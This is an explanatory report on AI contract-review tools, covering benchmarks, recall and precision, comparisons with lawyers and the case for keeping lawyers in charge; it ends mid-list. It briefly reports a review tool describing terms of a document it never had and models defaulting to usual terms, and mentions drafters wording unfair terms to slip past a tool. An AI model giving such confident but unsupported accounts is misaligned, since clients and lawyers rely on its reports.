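# Human Oversight of AI Contract-Review Tools: Lawyers' Review, Deliberate Exploitation and the Spread of Errors

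## What AI contract-review tools do and what makes a term unfair

An AI contract-review tool reads a draft contract and flags the terms that look risky or unfair to the side using it. Most current products also propose changes. Law firms and corporate legal departments used to buy these tools mainly from specialist suppliers, but during 2026 the large AI companies released their own legal products. Ambrogi (2026), in *Microsoft Launches Copilot for Legal*, counted Microsoft as the fourth to do so in five months, after Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

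The makers of AI contract-review tools offer them as aids to lawyers, partly because the software makes mistakes. Microsoft's *Copilot for Legal*, a transparency document for users, classes everything the product generates as advisory and lists known failures, including that it can miss relevant clauses in long documents. Another reason is that a drafter who knows that a reader relies on a tool could word an unfair term so that the tool misses it. For both reasons, lawyers are advised to check the result. How good that advice is depends on what the tools do at each stage of a negotiation and on what people mean by an unfair term.

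### One agreement from draft to signature

Suppose a hospital group wants to buy a staff-scheduling service. The supplier sends its standard master services agreement, a contract that sets the general terms for everything it will provide over several years. Each clause deals with one matter, such as termination or liability. Under this draft, the supplier may change the service whenever it likes and will never owe the hospital more than one month's fees in damages, and the hospital cannot leave before the third year.

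The hospital's lawyer checks the draft clause by clause against the hospital's playbook, its written list of preferred, acceptable and unacceptable positions. Harvey's *How We Rebuilt Playbook Review as a Multi-Agent System*, an engineering account from a company that sells AI software to lawyers, lists the usual parts of a playbook rule: the ideal term, the fallbacks, the dealbreakers, guidance on applying the rule, and whether the contract may omit the clause. On liability, the hospital might want a cap of twelve months' fees, settle for six and refuse anything lower. The lawyer changes the draft's cap from one month's fees to twelve, makes similar changes elsewhere and sends back a redline, a draft that shows each proposed change against the previous version. Harvey says a review takes from 20 minutes to five hours, depending on the contract.

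The supplier, now the counterparty, replies with its own redline. Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra (2026), in *Extending Harvey’s Legal Agent Bench to In-House Contracting*, built test tasks for AI systems around this stage of a negotiation. In their worked example, a heavily negotiated services agreement comes back with, among other edits, a 50% early-termination fee and a switch to Delaware law. A competent reviewer accepts the points on which the parties have converged, keeps negotiating others, refuses some new demands outright and refers some disputes to a person with more authority. To sort them, the reviewer needs the contract, the earlier drafts and the emails in which each side made concessions. Suppose the hospital's supplier agrees to a six-month cap, keeps its right to change the service and adds a fee for leaving early. The lawyer refers the fee to the finance director, the two sides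 exchange one more draft, and they sign.

Either side can use a tool at any of these points. For a first review like the hospital's, Microsoft's instructions for Copilot say that the user uploads a playbook and the software breaks it into topics, each with rules and example clauses. The user checks those rules, corrects them if necessary and starts the review. Copilot then works through the contract topic by topic and, where the text departs from a rule, suggests an edit as a tracked change. The user can accept or dismiss each edit, or click "Accept All". Copilot may not flag a clause if the playbook has no rule on its subject. Later in the negotiation, Copilot can also explain the other side's changes and who benefits from them, or compare a new draft with the terms already agreed.

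Ambrogi reports, based on Microsoft's figures, that more than 1,800 early users of the company's tool kept roughly seven in ten of the nearly 100,000 edits it generated. Some of the edits they kept may have been wrong, and the acceptance rate does not count edits the tool should have proposed but did not.

### Finding, judging and rewording

Reviewing a contract involves several kinds of work, and a tool can be good at one and poor at another. In *CUAD*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) distinguished the lowest level, "contract analysis", which is finding the relevant clauses in what may be hundreds of pages, from the highest, "counseling", which is advising a particular client on the risk those clauses carry. They built a dataset for contract analysis. Law students with 70 to 100 hours of training labelled 13,101 clauses in 510 contracts under 41 headings, such as governing law and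 renewal term, and experienced lawyers checked their work. Lawyers find searching for these clauses tedious because they make up only about a tenth of the average contract.

Reviewing the liability cap in the hospital's agreement involves finding it on page 31 and then judging that one month's fees is too little, because a failure of the service could leave a ward without nurses. That judgment can't be made from page 31 alone. According to Harvey, the same clause can be fine in one deal and unacceptable in another, depending on which party the lawyer represents, who wrote the draft and how many rounds of negotiation have taken place.

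Proposing new wording takes skill beyond flagging a term. Lawyers prefer the smallest edit that solves the problem because opposing counsel will scrutinise every changed word. A tool that rewrites a whole clause to change three words slows the deal down. An edit can also be sound in itself but contradict something later in the contract. Harvey therefore scores its system's flags and redlines separately. It scores flags as correct or incorrect classifications, and redlines against criteria that lawyers helped write for each example.

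### Trained classifiers and language-model assistants

The older kind of tool is a classifier trained on sentences that people have labelled. It learns which features go with which label, then assigns one of those labels to each new sentence. *CLAUDETTE* (Lippi, Palka and colleagues, 2018) describes one such tool, built to help consumers and consumer organisations. The researchers labelled the terms of service of 50 online platforms, 12,011 sentences in all, marking eight kinds of clause that may be unfair to consumers, such as those that let a provider end the contract unilaterally. The word pairs "sole discretion" and "any time" were among the strongest indicators of a suspect sentence.

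Such a program gives a label without a reason. Ruggeri, Lagioia and colleagues (2020), in *Memory networks for consumer protection*, tried to fix this by doubling the collection to 100 contracts and adding reasons written by legal experts. Their system could then link a flagged clause to an explanation, for instance that a termination clause gives no grounds for ending the contract.

Most of the products launched in 2026 are built instead on large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text and can follow instructions in ordinary language. Users do not need to supply thousands of labelled clauses. In a guide to using its assistant Claude in negotiations, Anthropic suggests asking for a Word document with tracked changes and margin comments, or for a table of disputed terms in order of priority. Such an assistant can attempt all the work in the previous section, including the drafting.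 Harvey's current system assigns each playbook rule to a separate AI agent, which can search the rest of the contract and open an exhibit if the clause refers to one. A lead agent then reconciles conflicting edits. In Harvey's earlier version, the model that drafted redlines received one clause at a time, and its new text sometimes ended up in the wrong place.

The drawback of this flexibility is that a language model's mistake can come with a persuasive explanation, while a classifier's is only a wrong label. Microsoft warns its users that fluency does not indicate legal accuracy. Iain Murdoch, head of legal AI at the law firm Mills & Reeve, advises in the Law Society's *How solicitors are using AI tools for contract review* against assuming that generative AI suits every job, and recommends purpose-built machine-learning tools for strict data extraction.

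*Text to Trust* (2025) compared the two approaches on CLAUDETTE's data. Models trained fully on labelled clauses did best overall. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3-mini, given only instructions, were quick to deploy and caught a large share of the unfair clauses. Much stronger models have since replaced both, so the ranking may no longer hold.

### Three meanings of "unfair"

Lawyers informally call a term unfair if it creates a marked imbalance between the parties' rights and duties. Whether it is also unlawful depends on who the parties are.

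The European Union's *Council Directive 93/13/EEC* (1993) protects consumers from unfair contract terms. Under Article 3, a term is unfair if the parties did not negotiate it individually and if, contrary to good faith, it causes a significant imbalance in their rights and obligations to the consumer's detriment. An unfair term does not bind the consumer. An annex gives examples of terms that may be unfair, such as one that lets the seller alter the contract alone without a valid reason stated in it. Article 4 requires an assessment of all the circumstances and the contract's other terms, so a term's wording is not enough to show whether it is unfair. The same article excludes the price and the main subject of the contract from this assessment, provided that they are written in plain language.

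Lippi and colleagues had this test in mind when they called clauses "potentially" unfair. Courts had not yet ruled on many kinds of clause, and the same right to terminate might be harmless in one service but serious in another, where the customer would lose purchased apps or an email address.

The Directive doesn't protect the hospital, because it covers only individuals acting outside their trade or profession. A term between businesses can be severely one-sided and still lawful, and the usual remedy is to negotiate. World Commerce & Contracting's *Most Negotiated Terms 2024* (2024) ranks limitation of liability, price and indemnification (a promise to cover the other side's losses) highest.

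The Bundesnetzagentur's *Unfair contractual terms*, guidance from a German regulator, explains that under the EU's Data Act, unfair terms on data access and use do not bind a business on which the other party imposed them, in contracts concluded after 12 September 2025. German law has similar controls on standard terms in general. Under the Data Act, a term counts as imposed only if the business tried to negotiate it and failed, so a business that never objected because its review tool missed the term is not protected.

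A term can also seem unfair to the people who have to carry it out, even when the lawyers on both sides are content with it. An engineer who must provide "appropriate" security may have no way to know when they have met that duty.

### Unfairness in the eyes of those who perform the contract

Singhal, Anish and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Mitigating Perceived Unfairness in Contracts from a Non-Legal Stakeholder's Perspective*, studied this last kind of unfairness and tried to detect it automatically. The researchers, at TCS Research in India, surveyed fifteen non-lawyers who deliver projects under commercial contracts, including engineers, analysts, project managers and directors. Eleven described an imbalance in rights or obligations, such as one party's power to change or end the agreement alone. Nine complained of ambiguous language, and six of terms that ignored project needs such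 as delivery times for perishable goods. Four mentioned fairness towards individuals and social groups.

The researchers then showed the findings to three in-house lawyers, who accepted most of them but would not count ambiguity as unfairness. They said contracts use vague language deliberately, for coverage and flexibility. They advised against spelling everything out and preferred to clear up doubtful points before the work begins. With eighteen volunteers, recruited partly through the researchers' own connections, the study cannot show how common this disagreement is. The disagreement matters in practice because whoever labels the training data decides what the tool will flag.

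Here the non-lawyers decided which sentences were unfair. A sentence was "clearly unfair" if it caused a direct imbalance in the parties' rights or obligations, and "potentially unfair" if its ambiguity created a risk that somebody would fail to comply. Lippi and colleagues used "potentially unfair" to mean legal doubt instead. The three lawyers might well have treated many of the "potentially unfair" flags as false alarms, that is, flags on acceptable clauses.

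The contracts were 45 expired commercial agreements from nine industries, all from one vendor organisation. The researchers randomly picked 1,200 of the 5,940 sentences, and four non-lawyers labelled them. Two people labelled each sentence, and a third settled disagreements. The pairs' agreement was 0.64 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The labels used as the answer key were therefore open to some dispute.

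Only 34 of the 600 training sentences were clearly unfair, so Singhal and colleagues had ChatGPT write more until they had 179. They trained BERT, a language model from 2018, on the enlarged set, used it to label the unlabelled sentences, and retrained it on the labels in which it had most confidence. The final version classified 84% of 360 test sentences correctly, compared with 75.4% for Vicuna-13B, an open model that they prompted to reason step by step. They stopped retraining BERT when its accuracy on the test sentences no longer improved, so the 84% is probably slightly higher than its accuracy on new sentences would be.

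### Recall, precision and F1

An accuracy of 84% is a poor guide to how well a tool finds clearly unfair sentences, because they are rare. Of the 360 test sentences, 235 were fair, 99 potentially unfair and only 26 clearly unfair. If the only question were whether a sentence is clearly unfair, a tool that always answered no would be right for 334 sentences, or about 93%, but it would be useless to the hospital's lawyer.

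Recall is the share of problem clauses that a reviewer finds. The trained BERT model had a recall of 0.56 on clearly unfair sentences, which means that it found 14 or 15 of the 26. The others were misses, also called false negatives: sentences that it should have flagged and did not. Precision is the share of flagged clauses that are real problems. At a precision of 0.60, about ten of the model's roughly two dozen flags were false alarms, or false positives. F1 combines the two measures in what mathematicians call a harmonic mean:

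F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.60 × 0.56 ÷ (0.60 + 0.56) ≈ 0.58

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so a tool cannot get a high F1 by flagging everything or almost nothing. On the yes-or-no question above, the same results give about 94% accuracy, one point higher than the tool that flags nothing. Vicuna's F1 on clearly unfair sentences was 0.57, almost the same as BERT's, although its overall accuracy was almost nine points lower, mostly because of ambiguous sentences. All these scores are based on 26 examples, so catching one more or one fewer sentence changes recall by about four points.

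Developers can usually trade one measure for the other by changing how confident the software must be before it flags a clause. When Hendrycks and colleagues set their best 2021 model to find 80% of the relevant passages, its precision was 44%, so a lawyer would have read more than one irrelevant passage for each relevant one. CLAUDETTE's best combination of classifiers reached about 80% on both measures when tested on consumer terms, where the same few kinds of clause recur across platforms. These systems are now outdated, so current tools have to be tested separately.

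One contract required a system to prompt users to change their password "frequently, but in any case, at least once in 2 weeks". BERT wrongly labelled the sentence potentially unfair. "Frequently" is vague, but the words after it set a definite minimum, so the correct label was fair. About 40% of the misclassified sentences had this pattern of an ambiguous term followed by a condition that removes the ambiguity. Singhal and colleagues attribute these errors to the rarity of such sentences in their data. Vicuna tended to make the opposite error, labelling sentences with words like "frequently" and "adequate" as fair.

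The same difficulty arises between paragraphs. Lippi and colleagues found a clause in Dropbox's terms that sent all disputes to courts in San Francisco, followed by another that preserved the right of European consumers, among others, to use their local courts. The San Francisco clause is plainly unfair to a consumer in Rome if it is read without the second clause.

Singhal and colleagues imagined their classifier as part of a future negotiation assistant. Their closing ethics statement acknowledged that people might misuse such an assistant, including by "adversarial exploitation to deliberately introduce unfairness into contractual clauses", and that inaccurate predictions on unfamiliar text could have a ripple effect on negotiations. They therefore recommended using the assistant mainly as a supplement to speed up experts' reviews, and never as a substitute for lawyers' expertise. The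 researchers did not test whether a drafter could get an unfair term past the classifier, and nobody used it in a negotiation. The three lawyers commented on the questionnaire's findings without working with the software.

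## How accurate the tools are, alone and against lawyers

The best AI systems of late 2026 rarely invent facts about the documents they read, but they still leave something out of most long legal assignments. In the newest published test of contract proofreading, even the best model missed about a quarter of the errors. Lawyers also miss a great deal, and in most direct comparisons the software has done about as well as or better than lawyers working alone. However, companies that sell such software ran many of those comparisons.

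Almost all of these systems are newer than the 2023 classifier that found about half of the clearly unfair sentences in its test. In most of the experiments, a general language model is given a contract and a question. But the hospital's lawyer would use a finished product with a playbook, and the product could do better or worse than the model alone.

### Whole legal assignments

Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark, or LAB, gives an AI system a legal assignment, such as reviewing a commercial lease or planning the questioning of a witness, along with the documents it needs, and grades the finished work. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, runs its own version on 120 unpublished assignments from Harvey in 24 areas of law. In this version, described in *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*, three judges grade each piece of work criterion by criterion. Work that contains a material hallucination,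 meaning a significant claim that the source documents do not support, gets no credit.

Astra for Law, a version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra with a legal search index and instructions for legal research, has the highest published score. It met every requirement on 20.8% of the assignments, or about 25 of the 120, according to OpenAI's November 2026 product announcement, *Astra for Law leads in legal intelligence*. GPT-6.2 Astra without the legal additions did so on 15.0%, and Muse Wonder Full, the best model from another company, on 13.1%.

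Astra for Law averaged 0.03 material hallucinations per assignment, compared with 0.59 for Claude Opus 5.5, the best on this measure from outside OpenAI. Astra for Law's rate comes to about four hallucinations in the whole test, so invented facts can have caused at most a handful of its roughly 95 failures. In the rest, the work omitted something the grading criteria required or got it wrong.

One failed criterion is enough to fail an assignment, and an assignment can have dozens. LawNext's *Some Thoughts on Harvey's Launch of LAB* (2026) describes one with 57 criteria, covering nine legal issues that its designers had hidden in the documents. Suppose a system satisfies each criterion with a probability of 97%, independently of the others. Its chance of satisfying all 57 is

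0.97^57 ≈ 0.18

or 18%. Real criteria are not independent, since a system that overlooks an issue will fail every criterion about it, and other assignments have different numbers of them. But the calculation shows how a system can get nearly everything right and still pass fewer than one assignment in five.

OpenAI's results on another test show the same gap. On a set of 208 legal research questions from the testing company Vals AI, Astra for Law earned 90.9% of the available points but full credit on only 53.8% of the questions. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026), a report on a language model developed by Thomson Reuters, gives Claude Opus 4.8 a score of 86.9% on LAB itself, apparently with partial credit. When Artificial Analysis launched its all-or-nothing version of LAB, the top score was 14.2%, from a newer model, Claude Fable 5.

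LawNext reports that Harvey defends strict grading by arguing that a memo with eight of a deal's ten material risks is not 80% useful, because one of the missing two could ruin the transaction. That is right if the client relies on the memo unchecked, but the eight risks are a useful start for a lawyer who checks the memo and can find the other two. The all-or-nothing score is therefore best read as the share of work that needs no correction. It combines all 24 areas of law, so the score for contract review alone may be higher or lower.

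These scores are rising quickly. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 4.6% on Harvey's own version of the benchmark and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 14.6% under the same conditions. Scores also depend heavily on the model. In a separate run of Harvey's unpublished tasks, updated on 19 November 2026, Vals AI (2026) recorded 4.17% for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 1.67% for GPT-6.1 Terra. A buyer who has read the leading model's score may be buying a product that runs on a cheaper model.

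LegalBench, a collection of short legal reasoning tasks from 2023, produces much higher figures. Vals AI's *LegalBench* (2026), a public ranking, had Claude Fable 5 in first place on 1 October 2026 with 88.56%, and the next two models were also above 88%. Each question counts separately, so a wrong answer loses one mark. The tasks are also easier because each question specifies what to look for. A model may recognise a harsh liability cap when shown the clause but overlook it in a 90-page agreement. GPT-5, released in August 2025, is only two and a half points behind the leader, so the test no longer separates good models from very good ones.

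### Errors in finished contracts

Lawyers call the last check of an agreement before signature "scrubbing". They look for misused defined terms, wrong cross-references and inconsistent wording. This is slow, careful work on long documents, so it ought to suit a machine, which does not get tired.

Bang, Fielding and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ContractScrub*, using contracts that experienced lawyers had written for the purpose, with errors in nine categories. They measured recall in each category and averaged the results, so that a rare kind of error counts as much as a common one. In the abstract for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, only one model scored above 0.60. In the abstract of the 20 August 2026 version, an unnamed model scored 0.75.

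Chen and colleagues ran the same test, which has 44 contracts and 3,014 items, on several models from the first half of 2026. GPT-5.4 scored 65.4%, Claude Opus 4.8 61.7%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 59.6% and Claude Sonnet 5 51.1%. Models released since then are stronger and probably do better. Four of the six people behind ContractScrub also worked on Thomson Reuters' own model. The company sells software to lawyers and gains if customers believe general-purpose models need specialist training. This interest may have influenced the choice of task, but it is no reason to doubt the scores.

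A scrubbing error can be as costly as an unfair term. Suppose the hospital's agreement caps the supplier's liability "except as stated in clause 14", and clause 14 makes the supplier fully liable for leaks of staff data. During the negotiation somebody inserts a new clause 9, and the data clause becomes clause 15. If nobody corrects the reference, the exception now points to a clause about where to send notices, and the supplier can argue that the cap applies to data leaks as well. Each clause looks normal when read alone, so to find the error a reviewer has to follow the reference and check that the clause it points to makes sense there.

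Definitions cause the same trouble. If page 2 defines "Fees" as the fees for the month before a claim, a cap of "twelve times the Fees" on page 31 may be worth much less than a year's payments if the supplier charged little that month. A tool can detect this only by connecting two passages 29 pages apart.

*LLMs for Clause Rectification in German Employment Contracts* (Wardas, 2026) supports Harvey's practice of scoring flags and redlines separately. It compared GPT-4.1, which does not reason at length before answering, with four models that do. The reasoning models were less precise at detecting invalid clauses but better at repairing them with few unnecessary changes. GPT-5 tended to rewrite much more of a clause than Claude Opus 4.1 or DeepSeek's model did, for a similar legal result. All five models are now old, so the ranking is of little use to a buyer.

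### High recall from flagging almost everything

*Better Call CLAUSE* (Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash found about 92% of defective contracts. A supplier might advertise such a figure, but the paper's other results show that it can mean little.

The Arizona State University researchers started with real American contracts from Hendrycks and colleagues' CUAD dataset and from another collection, ContractNLI. They used an AI model to insert defects, producing more than 7,500 altered contracts. Some defects contradicted another part of the same contract and others contradicted a law. They ranged from vague wording and missing text to broken cross-references. A second round of AI checks removed weak examples, and three specialists in language technology then reviewed a quarter of the rest. The team tested GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5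 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, which were small or inexpensive models even in 2025. No lawyers took the test for comparison.

The simplest task was to say whether a document contained any discrepancy. On the CUAD contracts, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a recall of about 92% and a precision of about 49%. Together with its accuracy, those figures imply that roughly half the documents were unaltered and that the model answered yes for about 95% of those unaltered documents. In a batch of 200 contracts, it would have flagged about 91 of the 99 altered ones and 96 of the 101 unaltered ones. Always answering yes would have given a recall of 100% and slightly higher precision.

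Some of those false alarms may have been correct, because real contracts contain mistakes and the researchers counted every original as clean. Even so, the model flagged originals at least as often as altered versions, so its flags didn't help tell them apart. GPT-4o-mini flagged documents less often, but it was right on only about a third of the CUAD documents, while random guessing would be right on about half.

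The researchers also asked the models to locate and explain each defect, and other AI models graded the explanations from 0 to 5. Gemini 2.5 Flash got about 4 for clarity and between 1.9 and 2.6 for completeness, which is consistent with Microsoft's warning about fluent answers. No model named the right law for more than 14% of the defects that contradicted a law. Today's models are far better than these four.

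Too many flags take up a lawyer's time, even when the problem clauses are among them. *Abstention Errors and Segment Support in CUAD* (Tekin, 2026), a study by an independent researcher, tested an older trained classifier set to aim for 90% recall. On 102 test contracts, the classifier found 82.2% of the relevant passages, but to do so it returned 30,464 pieces of text, about 300 per contract, many of them overlapping. Only one in five of these pieces matched something the human labellers had marked.

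Anyone comparing products should therefore ask for recall and precision from the same test at the same setting. It also helps to know how many of the test contracts had no defects, because a test of only defective contracts can't show whether a tool flags everything.

### Clauses tilted against the client

None of these tests focuses on noticing that the other side's wording is unfavourable, which is the task that matters most to the hospital. *XLaw-JP-27B* (Shin, October 2026) comes closer. It presents a small open model for Japanese law and tests it on, among other things, 93 clauses from template contracts that the Japanese government published for start-ups. For each clause, the model had to act as the start-up's lawyer, list the risks and negotiating points, and propose a revision.

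The government's contracts come with an official commentary. Claude Opus 5.5 turned the commentary on each clause into a checklist of three to six points, then graded each model's answers against it. Shin's model covered 24% of the points and was weakest on clauses that favoured the other side, which a review is supposed to catch. The other open models of similar size covered between 17% and 23%. Opus covered 47.5%, but it graded its own answers, which Shin warns may have raised its score.

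The same small model passed the multiple-choice part of Japan's bar examination in three successive years. In 2026 it scored 130 out of 175, above the average for human candidates who passed. The legal knowledge the exam tests evidently did not carry over to spotting a client's risks.

One trademark licence, for example, required the licensee to "endeavour" to comply with trademark law. According to the official commentary, anyone may ask for the registration to be cancelled if a licensee misuses the mark, so the owner could lose the trademark. Opus mentioned cancellation, but Shin's model did not. It flagged absent royalties, an unclear scope and weak quality control, which are reasonable remarks about almost any licence.

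Shin tried to correct the weakness by planting one-sided terms, such as unlimited liability for one party, in 322 sound clauses and training the model to review them. The model's score barely changed. According to Shin, this is because the official commentary emphasises consequences particular to start-ups, such as obstacles to a later sale of the company, which the model could not learn from the planted terms.

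Shin works at Keio University and at X-Law, which offers the model as a free service, so the company had no reason to exaggerate the model's poor result on contracts. However, the study has no human score for comparison. A competent lawyer writing freely might also omit half the points in an official commentary, either by overlooking them or by deciding they were not worth raising.

### Comparisons with lawyers

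The best-known early comparison dates from 2018. LawGeex, which sold contract-review software, had its program and twenty experienced American lawyers look for legal issues in five non-disclosure agreements. The program was 94% accurate, and the lawyers averaged 85%. Non-disclosure agreements are short and much alike, and LawGeex had trained its program on them, so the result is weak evidence of how the program would compare with lawyers on a long services agreement.

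Language models reached a similar level without such training. *Better Call GPT, Comparing Large Language Models Against Lawyers* (2024) found them about as accurate as junior lawyers and outsourcing firms at identifying legal issues in contracts. The paper called the models superior because of their speed and low cost.

Harvey published a larger comparison in November 2025 (De la Roche, 2025, *Contract Intelligence*). It covered more than 4,000 answers to questions about contracts, such as whether an investment fund has a stated objective or how it divides its money when it closes. Harvey's review tool and lawyers it had hired answered the same questions. Where the tool and the lawyers disagreed, Harvey's legal staff decided who was right. The staff also checked a sample of the matching answers, since a shared mistake would otherwise have counted as correct. Overall, the tool and the lawyers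 did about equally well.

The tool and the lawyers made different kinds of mistakes. The tool sometimes made assumptions about documents it did not have. Given a side letter that referred to a main agreement, it might describe terms of that agreement without having access to it, whereas the lawyers noted that the information was missing. The tool could also be too literal. If a lease required the landlord's consent to a transfer, it might report that the tenant had to give notice as well as get consent, because asking for consent involves giving notice. The lawyers mostly made isolated slips, such as swapping buyer and seller or overlooking a phrase that changed a clause's meaning, and did not repeat them elsewhere.

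A tool that misunderstands a clause can repeat the mistake in every contract with a similar one, so a company planning checks can look for it systematically once somebody has noticed it. Slips by a tired lawyer are harder to search for, because finding one doesn't show where the next will be. De la Roche's account is a supplier's description of its own product. It gives examples but no full table of errors, though the pattern is plausible.

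Two other comparisons point in a similar direction. In September 2025, the research group LegalBenchmarks judged 56.7% of human lawyers' first drafts reliable, against 73.3% for the best AI model. In April 2026, Ivo, another supplier of contract-review software, paid for a test that compared its tool with a single lawyer on 19 contracts. Both scored below half marks, at 4.56 and 4.52 out of 10. The gap between them is too small to mean anything, and one lawyer can't represent the profession.

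Some suppliers' rankings leave out lawyers. LegalOn's *The Contract Review Benchmark 2026* (2026) places the company's own tool first for all 21 types of provision, after 3,282 head-to-head reviews against other models. A language model chose the better review without knowing which system had written it, and each comparison ran twice with the order reversed. Those precautions remove some kinds of bias, but choosing the better of two reviews does not show how many problems both missed.

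Together, these studies undermine the assumption that a lawyer's unaided review is the correct answer against which to judge a tool. The hospital's lawyer may miss the one-month liability cap simply because it is late on a Friday. The studies are less informative about the most serious errors, because an average score counts a missed renewal date the same as a missed liability cap unless the test's designers weight them differently.

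### Terms that are missing

A contract can harm a client through what it leaves out. Roy Choudhury and colleagues cite the American case Perini Corp. v. Greate Bay Hotel & Casino, in which a construction contract had no waiver of consequential damages, such as profits the owner loses because of a delay. The contractor was liable for $14.5 million, more than twenty times its fee.

When a term is missing, there is no sentence for a tool to flag. The reviewer has to know which terms the contract should contain and check for each one. If the hospital's draft does not require the supplier to return the staff data when the agreement ends, a classifier that labels sentences one by one will miss the omission. A language model may flag it if the playbook has a rule on returning data, or may do so unprompted.

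*ContractEval* (2025), a test of language models on commercial contracts, found that open-source models were more likely than proprietary ones to answer that a contract had no relevant clause when it had one. A lawyer who trusts that answer may overlook what the clause says, and may also ask the other side for a term that is already in the draft.

Tekin's classifier tended to make the opposite error. The test covered 41 kinds of clause in each contract, and in 2,938 cases the contract had no such clause. The classifier returned some text anyway in 45.4% of those cases. A lawyer who sees an unrelated passage under the heading "non-disparagement" may wrongly assume that the contract covers the subject.

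The classifier never returned anything for one rare kind of clause, which obliges a software supplier to deposit its source code with a third party. It therefore raised no false alarms in this category, but it also missed all five passages in the one test contract that had them. The contracts that Tekin used to set the classifier's thresholds had no example of this kind of clause.

On the ContractNLI documents in the CLAUSE experiment, all four models scored lowest at detecting omissions that broke a legal requirement, with F1 ranging from about 41% for Gemini 2.5 Flash down to 9% for Llama 3.3. Detecting such an omission requires knowledge of the legal requirement, which may explain the low scores. On the CUAD contracts, omissions were no harder to detect than other defects for most of the models.

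### Answers drawn from what contracts usually contain

A language model learns what contracts normally provide by training on a huge number of them. This helps it spot a missing clause, but it can also lead the model to report the usual term when the contract under review has an unusual one.

In *Generative Gap Filling*, a paper on how judges should fill gaps in contracts, law professors Arbel and Hoffman (2026) measured how much models rely on such expectations. They took three real contracts from court files, hid one clause in each and described a dispute that the clause would have settled. Participants saw the rest of the contract and chose among four possible outcomes, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. The participants were 465 members of the public, 77 law students, 48 lawyers and judges, and six language models from the first half of 2026, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4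 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The models chose the right outcome 88% of the time, the lawyers 59% and the public 55%. In one case, a music agency had arranged a concert for a performer, who then fell and had to cancel. A hidden clause in the contract gave the agency its commission even if the concert did not take place, unless the agency had been grossly negligent. The leading models chose the right outcome in this case more than 90% of the time.

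Arbel and Hoffman then repeated the test without the contract. The models were given only its title, the dispute and the possible answers, and were still right 68% of the time. For a fee agreement between an injured worker and a law firm, they did as well without the contract as with it. For the music agency contract, whose terms were unusual, accuracy fell almost to the level of guessing. When the contracts were rewritten to favour the opposite side, accuracy dropped to 60%, and the professors judged that the models kept too closely to their original predictions.

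A larger trial used 119 commercial contracts from US securities filings, most of them from 2026. The six models were right 87% of the time overall. They were right 93.6% of the time when the hidden clause followed the usual market or legal rule, but only 59.8% of the time when it departed from that rule. An AI model sorted the clauses into usual and unusual, so those exact figures are tentative. Accuracy also varied by type of contract or term, from 98% for promissory notes to 61% for indemnification.

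This is a harder task than contract review, because a reviewer can normally read the clause. The 59.8% therefore does not estimate how often a tool would misreport an unusual term in plain view. It does show that a model's errors are likely to make the contract seem more ordinary than it is when the model has not read the clause properly, when the clause is ambiguous, or when the relevant term is in a document the model does not have, as with Harvey's side letters.

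The third contract showed that other text can also mislead a model. A manufacturer had made extra bottles for a drinks company based on a forecast, and the models usually worked out that the company had to pay for them. But none of the 84 runs that got this right then chose the correct price. Nearly all picked the contract price, which appeared prominently in the first section, although the hidden clause used a different formula. Many of the lawyers had already gone wrong on whether the company had to pay, because they assumed it owed money only for bottles in a signed purchase order, a common arrangement that this contract didn't use.

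These results also affect how much to trust the benchmarks. If a test consists mainly of standard contracts, a model can answer many questions correctly from general knowledge, and its score will overstate how carefully it reads. A better test would include contracts with unusual terms, some that harm the client and some that help.

Using several models is only a partial remedy. In the 119 contracts, the six models tended to fail on the same clauses. All six failed to predict the same five, and on two of those they all chose the same wrong answer. The AI model classified all five as reversing a usual rule. One of them, in a licence agreement, let the licensee pass its rights to anybody without the owner's consent, which licences normally require.

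## The argument that the tools should assist lawyers and not replace them

Bloomberg Law, which sells contract-review software, advises customers to use it to supplement lawyers, not replace them. Singhal and colleagues gave similar advice. A tool supplements lawyers if a lawyer still makes the final decision on the contract and answers to the client if that decision is wrong, and it replaces them if a contract can go from draft to signature without a lawyer doing either.

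By this definition, a lawyer who clicks "Accept All" without reading is still using the tool as a supplement, because the lawyer makes the decision and takes the blame. A client told that the tool is a supplement therefore knows who is responsible, but not how carefully anyone read the contract.

### Between assistant and replacement

At Crosby, an American law firm built around AI, software does much of each contract review and a lawyer corrects and approves it. Its chief executive, Ryan Daniels, described this arrangement in Stanford Law School's interview *AI-Native, Lawyer-Centered* (2026). Crosby charges by the deal, and every week the whole company looks at how many minutes its lawyers spend on a task, to try to reduce them. The lawyers began to feel that they worked for the software, which kept sending them contracts unless they marked themselves unavailable. Crosby changed it so that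 lawyers ask for the next contract. The tool is still a supplement because the lawyers decide, but their decision adds less as they spend less time on it.

Other tools sort contracts and leave only some of them to lawyers. Anthropic's *Legal*, an add-on for Claude, sorts incoming confidentiality agreements into those fit for standard approval, those that counsel should look at and those that need a full review. Anthropic also tells users that licensed attorneys should review all outputs. A company that follows this advice has a lawyer check the standard agreements too, and saves less time. If it ignores the advice, the software's sorting is in effect the final decision on those agreements, and a harmful one classed as standard by mistake will be signed without a lawyer seeing it.

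LawFairy (2026), a technology-only law firm in England and Wales, announced a similar division of work. Its software applies fixed rules that lawyers have validated and delivers the result itself if those rules cover the whole matter. If the matter needs interpretation, negotiation or strategic judgment, the software instead prepares a case file for a traditional firm. Most contract negotiations would need at least one of these.

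Sometimes one person makes a decision and another is responsible for it. The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, has authorised Garfield.Law, a firm whose AI helps businesses recover unpaid debts through the small claims court. The client approves each step, so the software replaces the lawyer in making the decision, but named solicitors are still responsible for everything the system produces.

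Luminance sells the product that comes closest to fully replacing the lawyer. Its software reads an agreement, changes the risky parts, sends the draft to the other side and responds to the reply, which may come from the other side's AI. The company calls this "Autonomous by default, human in the loop by choice". When Luminance announced the current version in March 2026, only selected customers were testing it, and the announcement included no figures on the quality of the resulting agreements (Luminance, 2026).

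The argument for keeping a lawyer in charge has four premises:

- The tools make errors with serious consequences.
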